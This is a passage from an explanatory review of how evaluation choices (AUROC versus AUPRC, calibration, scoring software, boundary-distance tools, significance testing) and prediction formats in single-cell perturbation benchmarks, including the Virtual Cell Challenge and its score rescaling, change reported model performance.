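By 2026 this advice had reached guidelines and software. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025), in *MeshMetrics*, call the Metrics Reloaded guidelines widely adopted, and their program covers the distance-based metrics in those guidelines. Klontzas and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advise reporting Dice together with the normalised surface distance.

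Metric choice in everyday research papers is harder to judge. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95% of the segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, used Dice. That figure does not show how many also used a boundary metric, and the conference took place before *Metrics Reloaded* appeared in a journal in 2024.

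### Risk models need more than AUROC

Doctors may act on the actual probability that a risk model predicts for a patient. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a model such as MOTOR can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for models with a yes-or-no outcome and sorted them into five domains: discrimination (3 measures), calibration (6), overall performance (9), classification at a chosen threshold (11) and clinical utility (3). They checked whether each measure is proper, meaning that on average no wrong model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. They also checked whether it is either purely statistical or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both conditions, and only the F1 score met neither.

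Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is an improper measure because a wrong model can score higher than the correct one. Suppose 100 women each have a 20% risk of a malignant tumour, and surgeons operate extensively when the predicted risk is 10% or more. If a model correctly predicts 20% for every woman, all of them have extensive surgery and about 20 are classified correctly. A model that wrongly predicts 5% for everyone leads to no extensive surgery, yet classifies about 80 correctly. Net benefit ranks the correct model higher because it subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting each false positive by p / (1 − p), where p is the threshold. The weight here is one ninth, so the correct model has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80/9 = 0.11 and the wrong one has 0.

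Van Calster and colleagues, whose guidance came out in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommend four things as essential to report:

- the AUROC, for discrimination
- a calibration plot, which sets predicted risks against observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
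- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the event.

The calibration plot matters because an average can hide errors. If 10% of patients die, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is right on average but cannot distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. A decision curve compares a model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and of treating no one over a range of risk thresholds. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries agreed on thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly, while a 40% threshold means accepting three for every two.

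Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on medical consequences rather than chosen to optimise a statistic. Researchers do not always follow this. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, which tests models that use a light-based pulse sensor, reports AUROC, calibration plots and decision curves, but sets its threshold so that the model identifies at least 80% of high-risk children. Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum sensitivities in general, because the same minimum can imply very different trade-offs depending on how common the outcome is.

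Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, match metrics to decisions:

| | Doctors decide about each patient separately | A fixed number of places is available |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known in advance | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision or recall among the top patients |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUPRC |

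Flores and colleagues regard accuracy as an unrealistic special case of net benefit in which both kinds of error count equally. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). It equals the average loss from the model's errors over all possible decision thresholds. Critics have objected that this includes thresholds no doctor would use, so Flores and colleagues derive a version restricted to a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

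On this scheme, AUROC suits allocating scarce beds better than it suits most treatment decisions, so Flores and colleagues would probably give it less prominence than Van Calster and colleagues do. The disagreement has little practical effect if a paper also reports net benefit, but few seem to. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at the two general conferences, and AUROC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score.

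### AUROC or AUPRC for rare outcomes

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is the better metric when the outcome is rare. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and 135 cite only sources that do not make the claim.

They also showed mathematically how the two metrics differ. Let FPR(t) be the share of negative cases that score above t. Then

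AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negative cases) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

In both formulas, t runs over the scores of the positive cases. The extra division gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where few cases score higher. This weight depends on a case's position in the ranking, not on how rare the outcome is.

As an example, a model ranks six invented patients from highest to lowest risk, with D for a patient who died and S for one who survived. Average precision, a common way of calculating AUPRC, is the mean of the precision at each death in the ranking.

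| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| S D S S D S | 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.500 | 0.45 |
| **D S** S S D S | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| S D S **D S** S | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The lower two rankings each correct one mistake by swapping two neighbouring patients, shown in bold. Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount, but the swap at the top raises average precision five times as much as the other. The top swap helps a hospital that can send a specialist to only one patient, while the other helps a hospital that can check four, because that hospital then reaches both patients who will die.

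McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top-ranked predictions matter, for instance when choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where a missed case is the worse error, and for comparing models when nobody knows yet how much each type of error matters.

They also found that selecting models by AUPRC can favour patient groups in which the outcome is much more common, because the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to lie within those groups. In simulations with event rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, selection by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the AUROC of the 1% group fell. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates.

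Several researchers still defend AUPRC. Klontzas and colleagues call it far more informative than AUROC at low prevalence, because large numbers of true negatives can make AUROC misleadingly high. The benchmark of pathology models for breast cancer used AUPRC as one of its two main metrics, partly because it penalises false positives more heavily. A post on Blopig, a research group's blog, acknowledges the bias that McDermott and colleagues describe when developers optimise for AUPRC, but still considers AUPRC a good evaluation metric.

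Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, scored the same simulated classifiers on data with different shares of positive cases. At one point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives for each positive and 0.39 with 99, while AUROC was the same in both settings. A nurse answering the alarms would find a much larger share of them false in the second setting, a difference that could not be seen from AUROC alone.

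Richardson and colleagues conclude that AUROC is the better measure of a classifier, because AUPRC also depends on the prevalence in the dataset. Subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect of prevalence. For readers interested in the top of the ranking, they suggest a partial AUROC limited to low false positive rates. Van Calster and colleagues reject both the partial AUROC and AUPRC, since each mixes discrimination with an indirect judgement about how much different errors matter. Their position seems the clearest. If the number of false alarms matters, a paper can report precision or net benefit at the threshold doctors will use.

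Another worry is that AUROC becomes unstable when events are rare. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), by researchers who develop suicide risk models, tests whether the event rate or the number of events is responsible. A standard approximation suggests that the number matters more. For a model with a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.039 with 50 deaths among 500 patients and 0.038 with 50 deaths among 5,000. With 500 deaths among 5,000 patients, it falls to 0.012.

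### One classifier, six AUPRC values

Researchers who agree on AUPRC may still get different values for the same model if they use different software. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten programs that they estimate more than 3,000 published studies have used. When they ran all ten on one classifier that identifies a type of immune cell, the programs returned six different AUPRC values between 0.416 and 0.684. Most of the programs agreed on AUROC.

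The programs differ in how they connect the points of the precision–recall curve. The problem is worst when many cases share a score, because tied cases produce only one point. For example, if a model gives every patient the same risk in a group where 10% are positive, any threshold flags either everyone or no one. Flagging everyone gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, which is the only real point on the curve.

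Average precision multiplies the precision at each point by the increase in recall and sums the products. If the only point has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, the result is 0.10 × (1 − 0) = 0.10, the chance level. Some programs instead add a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, join the two points with a straight line, and calculate the area under it, which is (1 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.55.

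When models are scored by different methods, a useless model can beat a useful one. In the breast cancer benchmark, the HER2 models had an average precision of 0.41 to 0.45. A model that gave every slide the same score would have about 0.21 by the same method, but 0.61 if the area under its precision-recall curve were calculated by straight-line interpolation.

Classifiers often give tied scores. A random forest with 100 trees that each vote yes or no can give only 101 different scores. Chen and colleagues' immune cell classifier gave only two, because it labelled one cluster of cells positive and all the others negative.

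The choice of program can also change a ranking. Chen and colleagues used several programs to rescore the 13 teams in a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy. One team ranked first in three of the calculations, tenth in four and last in seven. Scores from two of the programs, PerfMeas and MLeval, had a correlation of −0.76 across the teams.

### Distances that depend on the program

Programs that compute boundary metrics also give different results. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) compares 11 open-source tools on the same pairs of outlines. Some Hausdorff distances differed by more than 100 millimetres, and several differences between tools were statistically significant. A researcher could therefore report a significant improvement just by switching tools.

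Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. One stray pixel can determine the Hausdorff distance, so many researchers report the 95th percentile instead of the maximum, but programs calculate this percentile in different ways. Model X from the brain scan missed a lesion whose outline is 8 millimetres long. The radiologist's outlines total 88 millimetres, so 9% of that length is far from anything the model drew, and the 95th percentile of the distances from the radiologist's outlines is about 31 millimetres. Some programs calculate the percentile separately in each direction and report the larger value, here 31 millimetres. Others pool the distances in both directions, so the missed lesion makes up 8 of 168 millimetres, or 4.8%, and the 95th percentile is 0, a perfect score.

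The 11 tools also use five different methods to find the outline in a grid of pixels, and they handle empty images inconsistently. Podobnik and Vrtovec point out that most code gives every point on the outline equal weight, although points on flat edges and at corners represent different lengths. Grids also limit the possible distances. With cubic voxels of 1 millimetre, the distance between two voxel centres can be 1 or 1.41 millimetres but nothing in between, so tolerances of 1.1 and 1.4 millimetres give the same normalised surface distance.

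MeshMetrics converts each mask into a surface of connected lines or triangles and weights each piece by its size. Its developers compared it with two established tools on 80 pairs of tumour outlines from mammograms, with 1-millimetre pixels. For the maximum distance, neither tool differed from MeshMetrics by more than 0.4 millimetres. For the 95th percentile, the largest difference was 6.7 millimetres for Google DeepMind's tool and 84.8 millimetres for the software package named after *Metrics Reloaded*, which gives advice on choosing metrics.

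These differences are relative to MeshMetrics, whose developers ran the comparison. They have a sound mathematical reason to prefer it, because its results approach the exact value as the pieces of surface get smaller. But a pixel mask doesn't contain the true outline, so any method of drawing a surface through it adds an assumption.

### What a shared metric has to specify

A metric's name leaves several decisions open. In the invented cases below, the predictions are the same and only the scoring rule changes.

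| Decision | Case | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of averaging | The model finds 36 of one patient's 40 lesions and neither of another's 2 | 0.86 over lesions, 0.45 over patients |
| Ties | Every patient has the same score and 10% are positive | AUPRC of 0.10 or 0.55 |
| Failed runs | The model crashes on 5 of 50 scans and has a Dice of 0.90 on the others | 0.90 without the failures, 0.81 if they count as 0 |
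| Empty cases | 10 of 50 patients have no lesion and the model correctly marks none; Dice is 0.80 for the others | 0.80, 0.84 or 0.64 |
| Threshold | A model correctly gives 100 women a risk of 20% each | Accuracy of 0.20 at a threshold of 10%, 0.80 at 50% |

When the reference and predicted segmentations are both empty, Dice becomes 0 divided by 0. A program may leave these patients out, give them 1 for a correct answer, or give them 0. Failed runs also need a rule because models tend to fail on difficult scans, so leaving the failures out would favour a model that crashes often.

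Researchers also have to state which data they calculate the metric on, since rescaling the values first can raise some scores. Chen and colleagues ask authors to name the program, its version and its method, and recommend reporting AUPRC from two programs with different methods where possible. For a benchmark, it is simpler to collect every model's predictions and score them all with one script. Anyone can then rescore the stored predictions if the script has an error.

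### Differences that chance can produce

Even when models are scored with the same metric and code, differences between them can be due to chance. Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% printed the best result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the differences were statistically significant. The median difference was 0.01 in both accuracy for classification and Dice for segmentation. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

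The estimated probability that a paper's top method was not really better than the runner-up exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. In the papers above 5%, the published evidence was too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard, though the claims may still be true.

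The estimate depends on how similar the two models' results are on each case. Papers rarely report this similarity, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other datasets. Their conclusions held when they assumed higher or lower values.

When two models are tested on the same images, the uncertainty in their difference in accuracy depends on how often they disagree. Suppose model A is right on 405 of 500 images and model B on 400, a difference in accuracy of 0.01. If they disagree on 25 images, A must be right on 15 of these and B on 10. A paired test uses only these 25 images, because the other 475, on which both models are right or both are wrong, don't show which is better. A split of 15 to 10 could easily happen by chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.03. If the models disagreed on 105 images, with a split of 55 to 50, the interval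 would widen to about −0.03 to 0.05.

With 4,000 images and the same rates of error and disagreement, the interval would be 0.003 to 0.017, which excludes 0. This agrees with simulations by Christodoulou and colleagues, who found that supporting a difference of 0.01 in accuracy requires a test set at least eight times the median size. For Dice, they found that researchers need ten times the median, or about 620 scans.

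When a metric has no simple formula for its confidence interval, researchers can use the bootstrap. A program draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the metric on the new set and repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Van Calster and colleagues used this method to obtain an interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for ADNEX's AUROC of 0.91. To compare two models, the program should score both on each resampled set and record the difference, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better on the same patients. The program also has to draw whole patients, not single lesions or images, to avoid the pseudoreplication described for drug screens.

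The bootstrap keeps the trained model fixed, so researchers have to retrain the model to measure how much the score would change with another random starting point or training set. The breast cancer benchmark, for example, split its patients at random in ten ways and reported the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ten scores. With only ten scores, these percentiles are close to the lowest and highest values, so the interval is rough.

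In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their patients, so the five scores are not independent. When estimating the variance of the average difference between two models' scores, a common correction adds the ratio of test cases to training cases to the factor 1/k, where k is the number of folds. With five folds, this factor rises from 0.20 to 0.45, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large.

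None of these intervals covers the drop in score when a model moves to another hospital.

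## How rescaling and gene selection change scores in single-cell prediction

Scoring every model's predictions with the same script removes differences between scoring programs, but scores still depend on the form of the predictions. Models that predict how a cell changes after biologists silence a gene may return counts or their logarithms, cover 1,000 genes or 18,000, and describe single cells or averages across cells. These choices can change a score as much as switching models would.

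### From molecules to a profile

Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. For technical reasons, it captures more molecules from some cells than from others, so researchers can't compare the raw counts directly. Suppose a control cell, in which no gene was silenced, yields 5,000 molecules, 50 of them from gene B. A cell with a silenced gene also yields 50 from gene B, but out of 10,000, so gene B's share is half as large. Normalisation corrects for the uneven capture by rescaling every cell to the same total. With a total of 10,000, gene B has a value of 100 in the control cell and 50 in the other.

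Some pipelines use 10,000 as the common total, and others use the median total of the dataset's own cells, which can be 50,000 or more. Most then replace each value x with ln(1 + x), because a few very active genes would otherwise dominate any error. Adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero. In this invented example, silencing a gene halves the activity of two others:

| | Total of 10,000 | Change in logarithm | Total of 50,000 | Change in logarithm |
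|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene B | 100 → 50 | −0.68 | 500 → 250 | −0.69 |
| Gene D | 1 → 0.5 | −0.29 | 5 → 2.5 | −0.54 |

The choice of total hardly affects the change in gene B, but it nearly doubles the change in gene D, because the added 1 is large compared with gene D's values. The logarithm also changes how much each gene contributes to the squared error. With a total of 10,000, a model that predicts no change has a squared error 10,000 times larger for gene B than for gene D before the logarithm, and about six times larger after it.

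In *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) processed the same raw counts from real data in two common ways. The pattern of increases and decreases stayed much the same, but the overall size of the effects differed substantially.

Researchers usually average all cells with the same silenced gene into one profile, called a pseudobulk. The result also depends on whether they take logarithms before or after averaging. If a gene has a value of 0 in one cell and 100 in another, the average of ln(1 + value) is 2.3, but ln(1 + average value) is 3.9.

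Many pipelines also keep only the highly variable genes, whose activity differs most between cells. This changes any error averaged over genes. If a model is wrong by 1 on 20 genes and perfect on the rest, its mean absolute error is 0.01 over 2,000 genes and 0.001 over 20,000.

### Activity or change in activity

A correlation can compare the predicted activity of the genes with the measured activity, or the predicted changes with the measured changes. The results can be opposite, as in this invented case:

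| Logarithm of activity | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control cells | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Measured after silencing | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Predicted | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The model predicts both changes the wrong way round, so the correlation between predicted and measured changes is −1. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is still 0.97, because some genes are always more active than others and most genes do not respond.

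In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. The correlation between predicted and measured activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, and the weakest perturbations seemed easiest to predict because the cells had barely changed. When the researchers instead scored the predicted changes in activity, the strongest perturbations were easiest because their effects stood out from the noise.

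### Deep models against sums and averages

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared seven deep learning models with very simple models. Five of the seven were foundation models pretrained on the gene activity of large numbers of cells, and the other two were GEARS and CPA.

One test used leukaemia cells of the line K562, in which biologists had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs and tested them on the other 62 pairs, with five random splits. Their additive baseline needs no training on pairs:

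predicted activity = activity with gene 1 boosted + activity with gene 2 boosted − control activity

All values are logarithms, so the baseline adds the two changes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. The researchers calculated the main error on the 1,000 most active genes, but they reached the same overall result when they used the correlation of changes and when they used the genes that changed most.

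The additive baseline cannot predict an interaction, which is a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. Finding interactions is a good reason to use a more complex model, so the researchers tested this ability separately. They identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model found them better than a baseline that always predicts the control profile.

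The researchers also tested genes whose silencing was not in the models' training data, using two datasets from K562 and one from RPE1, a line derived from the retina. The baselines were the average profile of all perturbations in the training data and a linear model that describes each gene and each perturbation by ten numbers. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. The best predictions came from the same linear model when it had learned its description of the perturbations from experiments in another cell line. Pretraining on ordinary cells helped only slightly.

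The comparison covers four datasets. The researchers mostly used the models' default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. To reduce the risk of an unfair comparison, they asked the original developers to review the code.

### A response that most perturbations share

An average profile is hard to outperform partly because many perturbations have similar effects. In RPE1 cells, for example, 46% of the perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of the control cells. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, attribute the difference to chromosome damage, which makes these cells stop dividing whichever perturbation caused it.

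Suppose the average perturbation changes four genes by −2, +2, 0 and 0, and one particular perturbation changes them by −2, +2, +0.5 and −0.5. A model that always predicts the average reaches a correlation of 0.97 with the measured changes, although it has learned nothing about this perturbation. The average has the same role here as the mean-effects predictor in drug response.

Viñas Torné and colleagues tested CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT on ten datasets. They normalised each cell to the median total count, took logarithms, and kept the 5,000 most variable genes plus the silenced genes. When they correlated predicted and measured changes over these genes, the average of the training perturbations beat the three models on all ten datasets. When they used only the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT beat the average on the three datasets from one melanoma study, and the average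 did as well or better on the other seven.

The models' scores also depended on how similar the perturbations' effects were within each dataset. Viñas Torné and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each perturbation's effect and the average effect. This measure is 1 when two effects have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the datasets, it correlated with GEARS's score at 0.95 and with scGPT's at 0.91. The highest similarity they quote, 0.76, is for the Adamson dataset, whose makers had chosen genes from one biological process. A developer could therefore report a better score by choosing a dataset with more similar effects.

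Systema calculates changes from the average perturbed profile instead of the control profile. In the four-gene example, the measured changes become 0, 0, +0.5 and −0.5, and the average predictor can no longer score because its predicted changes are all zero. On the real data, all correlations for unseen single genes fell to low values, with scGPT marginally ahead. With this reference, however, a few cells can change the direction of the measured effect when a perturbation differs little from the average, so the score is mostly noise.

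### Which genes the verdict depends on

Several 2026 benchmarks find models that beat the simple ones, but only on some metrics. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, most methods could not reliably identify the genes that a perturbation affects. The clear exception was PerturbNet, which generates a population of cells instead of one average. Its predicted lists of the most affected genes had a mean overlap of 0.56 with the measured lists. For pairs of genes where the models had seen the effect of perturbing each gene alone, adding or averaging the two effects often still beat the complex models on correlation.

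*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and three simple baselines, all with the same genes as inputs. On a set of cancer cell lines, BioLORD ranked first for predicting activity and PRNet for finding the affected genes. A linear baseline came third when the researchers combined both criteria with results from a second dataset.

They also tried a harder test for unseen genes, in which the silenced genes were less similar to those in training. The squared error fell by about 10%, even though the overlap between the 50 most affected genes and the predicted ones dropped by 23%. They also compared two ways of selecting variable genes when combining several datasets for training, either picking them from the pooled cells or averaging the rankings from the separate datasets. On the large Replogle dataset, pooling slightly improved the error and the correlation but made the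 models worse at finding the 50 most affected genes.

On new drugs, two models predicted whether affected genes went up or down with about 81% accuracy, but their predicted effects were less than a third as large as the measured ones. The linear baseline predicted effects of about the right size, but its direction accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing.

Some metrics ignore which value belongs to which gene. If a model predicts +2 for gene A and 0 for gene B when the true values are 0 and +2, a metric that compares only the distributions of values gives a perfect score, because both contain the same numbers. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *AmbiModBench* that shuffling the gene labels did not change two such metrics, the energy distance and the Wasserstein distance.

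Huang and colleagues report each score as a gain over the training average on the same split. Their three datasets store responses on three different scales, one as differences between average counts and two with logarithms, so their squared errors are not comparable. They therefore scored whether models predicted the right direction of change for the genes that changed most, which rescaling does not affect. On RPE1, kernel ridge regression, a fairly simple method that can fit curves, beat the training average by 2.3 percentage points on the 100 genes that changed most (95% interval 1.5 to 3.2). There was no gain on K562, and the interval for the third dataset included zero. The RPE1 gain is small but held across six splits, so perturbation-specific prediction is possible.

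### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a public competition on this task in 2025. It silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured roughly 1,000 cells for each gene. Participants received the results for 150 genes as training data. The organisers used another 50 for a live leaderboard and the last 100 for the final test, according to the trade publication BiopharmaTrend. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

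Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three metrics:

- **Differential expression score.** This is the agreement between the predicted and the measured sets of genes that go up or down significantly.
- **Perturbation discrimination score.** For each silenced gene, the scoring program measures the distance from the predicted effect to the measured effects of all the silenced genes. The score is 1 if the right one is closest, 0 if it is farthest, and about 0.5 on average for guesses.
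- **Mean absolute error.** This covers all genes and was meant to catch predictions far from anything an experiment would produce.

The final score combined the three metrics, each measured relative to a baseline that predicted the average of the training data. Results worse than the baseline received no further penalty. Almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, so that metric stopped affecting the ranking, and teams could let their error grow without losing points. The second-placed team worked out that the discrimination score had about twice the weight of the differential expression score. According to lcmchris, a participant who blogged about the competition, the discrimination score ended up deciding it almost alone.

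Teams then found that multiplying all their predicted effects by a constant raised the discrimination score. Liu and colleagues, who came third, did this openly, choosing the constant by cross-validation on the training data. They published their analysis of the effect while the competition was still running.

### Why larger predictions scored higher

Take an invented case with two silenced genes, K and M, and two measured genes. Silencing K changes the measured genes by (5, 0) and silencing M changes them by (−1, 0). A model predicts (1, 4) for K. The challenge used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

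| Prediction for K | Distance to K's true effect | Distance to M's true effect | Discrimination score for K | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Three times larger: (3, 12) | 2 + 12 = 14 | 4 + 12 = 16 | 1 | 7 |

The original prediction has the same total size as K's true effect and the same direction for the first gene, but it is closer to M's effect only because M's effect is small. Tripling the prediction moves it farther from K's true effect but corrects the ranking.

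The algebra is easiest for the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For a prediction p multiplied by a constant c, and a true effect T,

squared distance = c² |p|² + |T|² − 2c (p · T)

Here |p| is the length of p, and p · T is the sum over genes of the product of the two effects, which is large when they agree. The first term is the same for every candidate, and the second favours perturbations with small effects. The third grows with c, so when c is large enough, the agreement between p and T determines the ranking. The Manhattan distance behaves similarly, but when c is very large, the ranking depends on whether the signs of the effects agree, with more weight on the genes that changed most.

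Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the constant does not affect it. In the example, the prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with K's effect and −0.24 with M's, so a discrimination score based on cosine similarity would be 1 in both rows.

Liu and colleagues used the measured effects of silencing 115 genes in K562 cells as predictions for silencing the same genes in the embryonic stem cells. The discrimination score was barely above 0.5, about the level of random predictions, with the Manhattan or Euclidean distance, but close to 0.8 with cosine similarity. Rescaling each prediction to the exact length of the true effect did not help, because perturbations with small effects still came out too close.

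Liu and colleagues deny that rescaling is a trick, because a larger constant only lets the score reflect directions that were already right. That is true of the prediction in the example, but the leaderboard is still unfair, because two teams with equally good predictions would get different scores if only one of them knew about the constant. Liu and colleagues recommend either using cosine similarity or scaling all predictions to the same length before scoring. They prefer to leave effect size out of this metric because it depends on the normalisation and on how well the silencing worked.

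Arc Institute decided that changing the rules during the competition would be unfair, so it added an additional prize of $100,000. For this prize, it ranked the 50 best entries on seven metrics, including the original three. Altos Labs won it with a model that generates single cells. The main prize went to a team from BioMap Research that combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene responds in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a regression method from 1970 that led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th.

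### One profile copied a hundred times

BioMap's winning model predicted one averaged profile per silenced gene. The differential expression score needs a group of cells, so the team repeated that profile many times, as is standard for models that predict averages. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) examined how this repetition affects the statistics.

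Scoring programs often use the Mann–Whitney test to decide whether a gene responds. The test ranks the values from two groups of cells together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Treating a hundred copies of one prediction as a hundred cells in this test is an extreme case of the pseudoreplication described for drug screens.

Suppose a gene's predicted activity is higher than its activity in 60 of 100 control cells, which is close to the middle. For a single predicted cell, the test statistic is 0.34 and the p-value is 0.73, so there is no sign of a response. Panagopoulos and colleagues derived the factor by which copying the predicted cell inflates the statistic. For 100 copies and 100 control cells, this factor is 7.62 even after the usual correction for ties, so the statistic rises to 2.6 and the p-value falls to about 0.009. With 1,000 copies, the p-value would be below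 one in a billion.

The researchers ran eight methods, including two averages, on six datasets. Of 620.9 million combinations of a perturbation and a gene, 67.1% were called significant, and 8.7% of those had a tiny predicted change. Even the average control profile, which contains no perturbation, seemed to differ significantly from the control cells in 69.2% of cases, probably because most genes are inactive in most cells. If only one cell in five has any molecules from a gene, the gene's average is above zero and so higher than its value in four out of five control cells.

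How much damage this does depends on the metric. Suppose silencing a gene really affects 30 others, and a model's copied profile makes 5,000 look significant. Panagopoulos and colleagues used two metrics that compare the top of the measured list with the top of the predicted list, up to a limit of N genes:

- **Overlap** never looks further than the number of genes that really responded. With N = 1,000, it compares the 30 measured genes with the model's top 30.
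- **Precision** looks as far as the predicted list goes. With N = 1,000, it checks how many of the model's top 1,000 genes are among the 30, so it cannot exceed 0.03.

When the researchers raised N from 50 to 4,000, the method with the best precision changed in 86.7% of the test folds. For overlap, correlation and squared error, it changed in a third of them or fewer. They then limited their main comparison to N of 50, 100 and 200, which reduces the problem without correcting the p-values:

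| Score × 100 | Squared error (lower is better) | Correlation of changes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, gene function labels | 12.68 | 54.77 | 7.19 |
| Random forest, scFoundation features | 11.77 | 51.92 | 7.10 |
| Average of training perturbations | 12.40 | 48.92 | 6.65 |
| Ridge regression, scFoundation features | 12.32 | 45.96 | 6.37 |
| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 | 6.33 |
| Linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 14.31 | 47.70 | 6.09 |
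| Average control profile | 14.59 | 33.23 | 4.69 |
| Large Perturbation Model | 25.14 | 26.70 | 4.42 |

Random forests did best, and the training average was again close behind. The scFoundation features come from a pretrained foundation model, so pretraining helped a simple predictor here. But all the models used default settings, which may have hurt the neural networks most.

The linear model did worse than the training average, unlike in the earlier comparison. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that scoring the 1,000 most active genes favoured the linear model in that comparison, since most of those genes do not respond. They did not test this, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had reached the same overall result for pairs of genes when they scored the most affected genes.

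Copying may also explain part of the disagreement about which models can find affected genes. A test designed for cells suits a model that generates realistic variation between cells, but a model that returns an average needs cells added before the test can be run. Li and colleagues found that most methods in their comparison identified too few affected genes, which they partly attribute to unrealistic variation in the predicted cells. With copied profiles, the same kind of model finds thousands of affected genes.

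### Fixing the scale and form of predictions

A benchmark for single-cell predictions therefore has to specify, besides the formula of its metric, whether it accepts counts or log-transformed values, which total it normalises to, which genes it covers, and whether it requires single cells or one average. If it requires single cells, it also has to specify how many, and what a model that predicts only averages should submit. Otherwise each team makes these choices itself, and their scores differ for reasons unrelated to biology.

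The 2026 edition of the challenge made several such changes. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, participants received no training set but could train on any other data. They had to predict the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking, and saw only control cells from each line. The final ranking combined six metrics, because a narrow score can lead teams to optimise the metric instead of the biology.

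Arc Institute's *cell_eval2*, the new scoring program, contains a preset with every parameter of the competition, so that anyone can reproduce the scoring. The six metrics cover different properties:

- discrimination between perturbations, now with cosine similarity
- the size of the error in gene activity
- whether the predicted directions of change are right
- how far down the list of genes the directions stay right
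- agreement on which genes respond
- the accuracy of the predicted size of each change

Multiplying every prediction by a constant no longer affects the discrimination score, and too large a constant increases the errors in activity and in the size of the changes. Each metric is scaled so that a baseline predicting the average response scores 0 and a repeat of the real experiment scores 1. If a computer has a suitable graphics card but lacks the matching program for testing genes, the scoring stops with an error instead of silently using a substitute, which would shift every number based on those tests.

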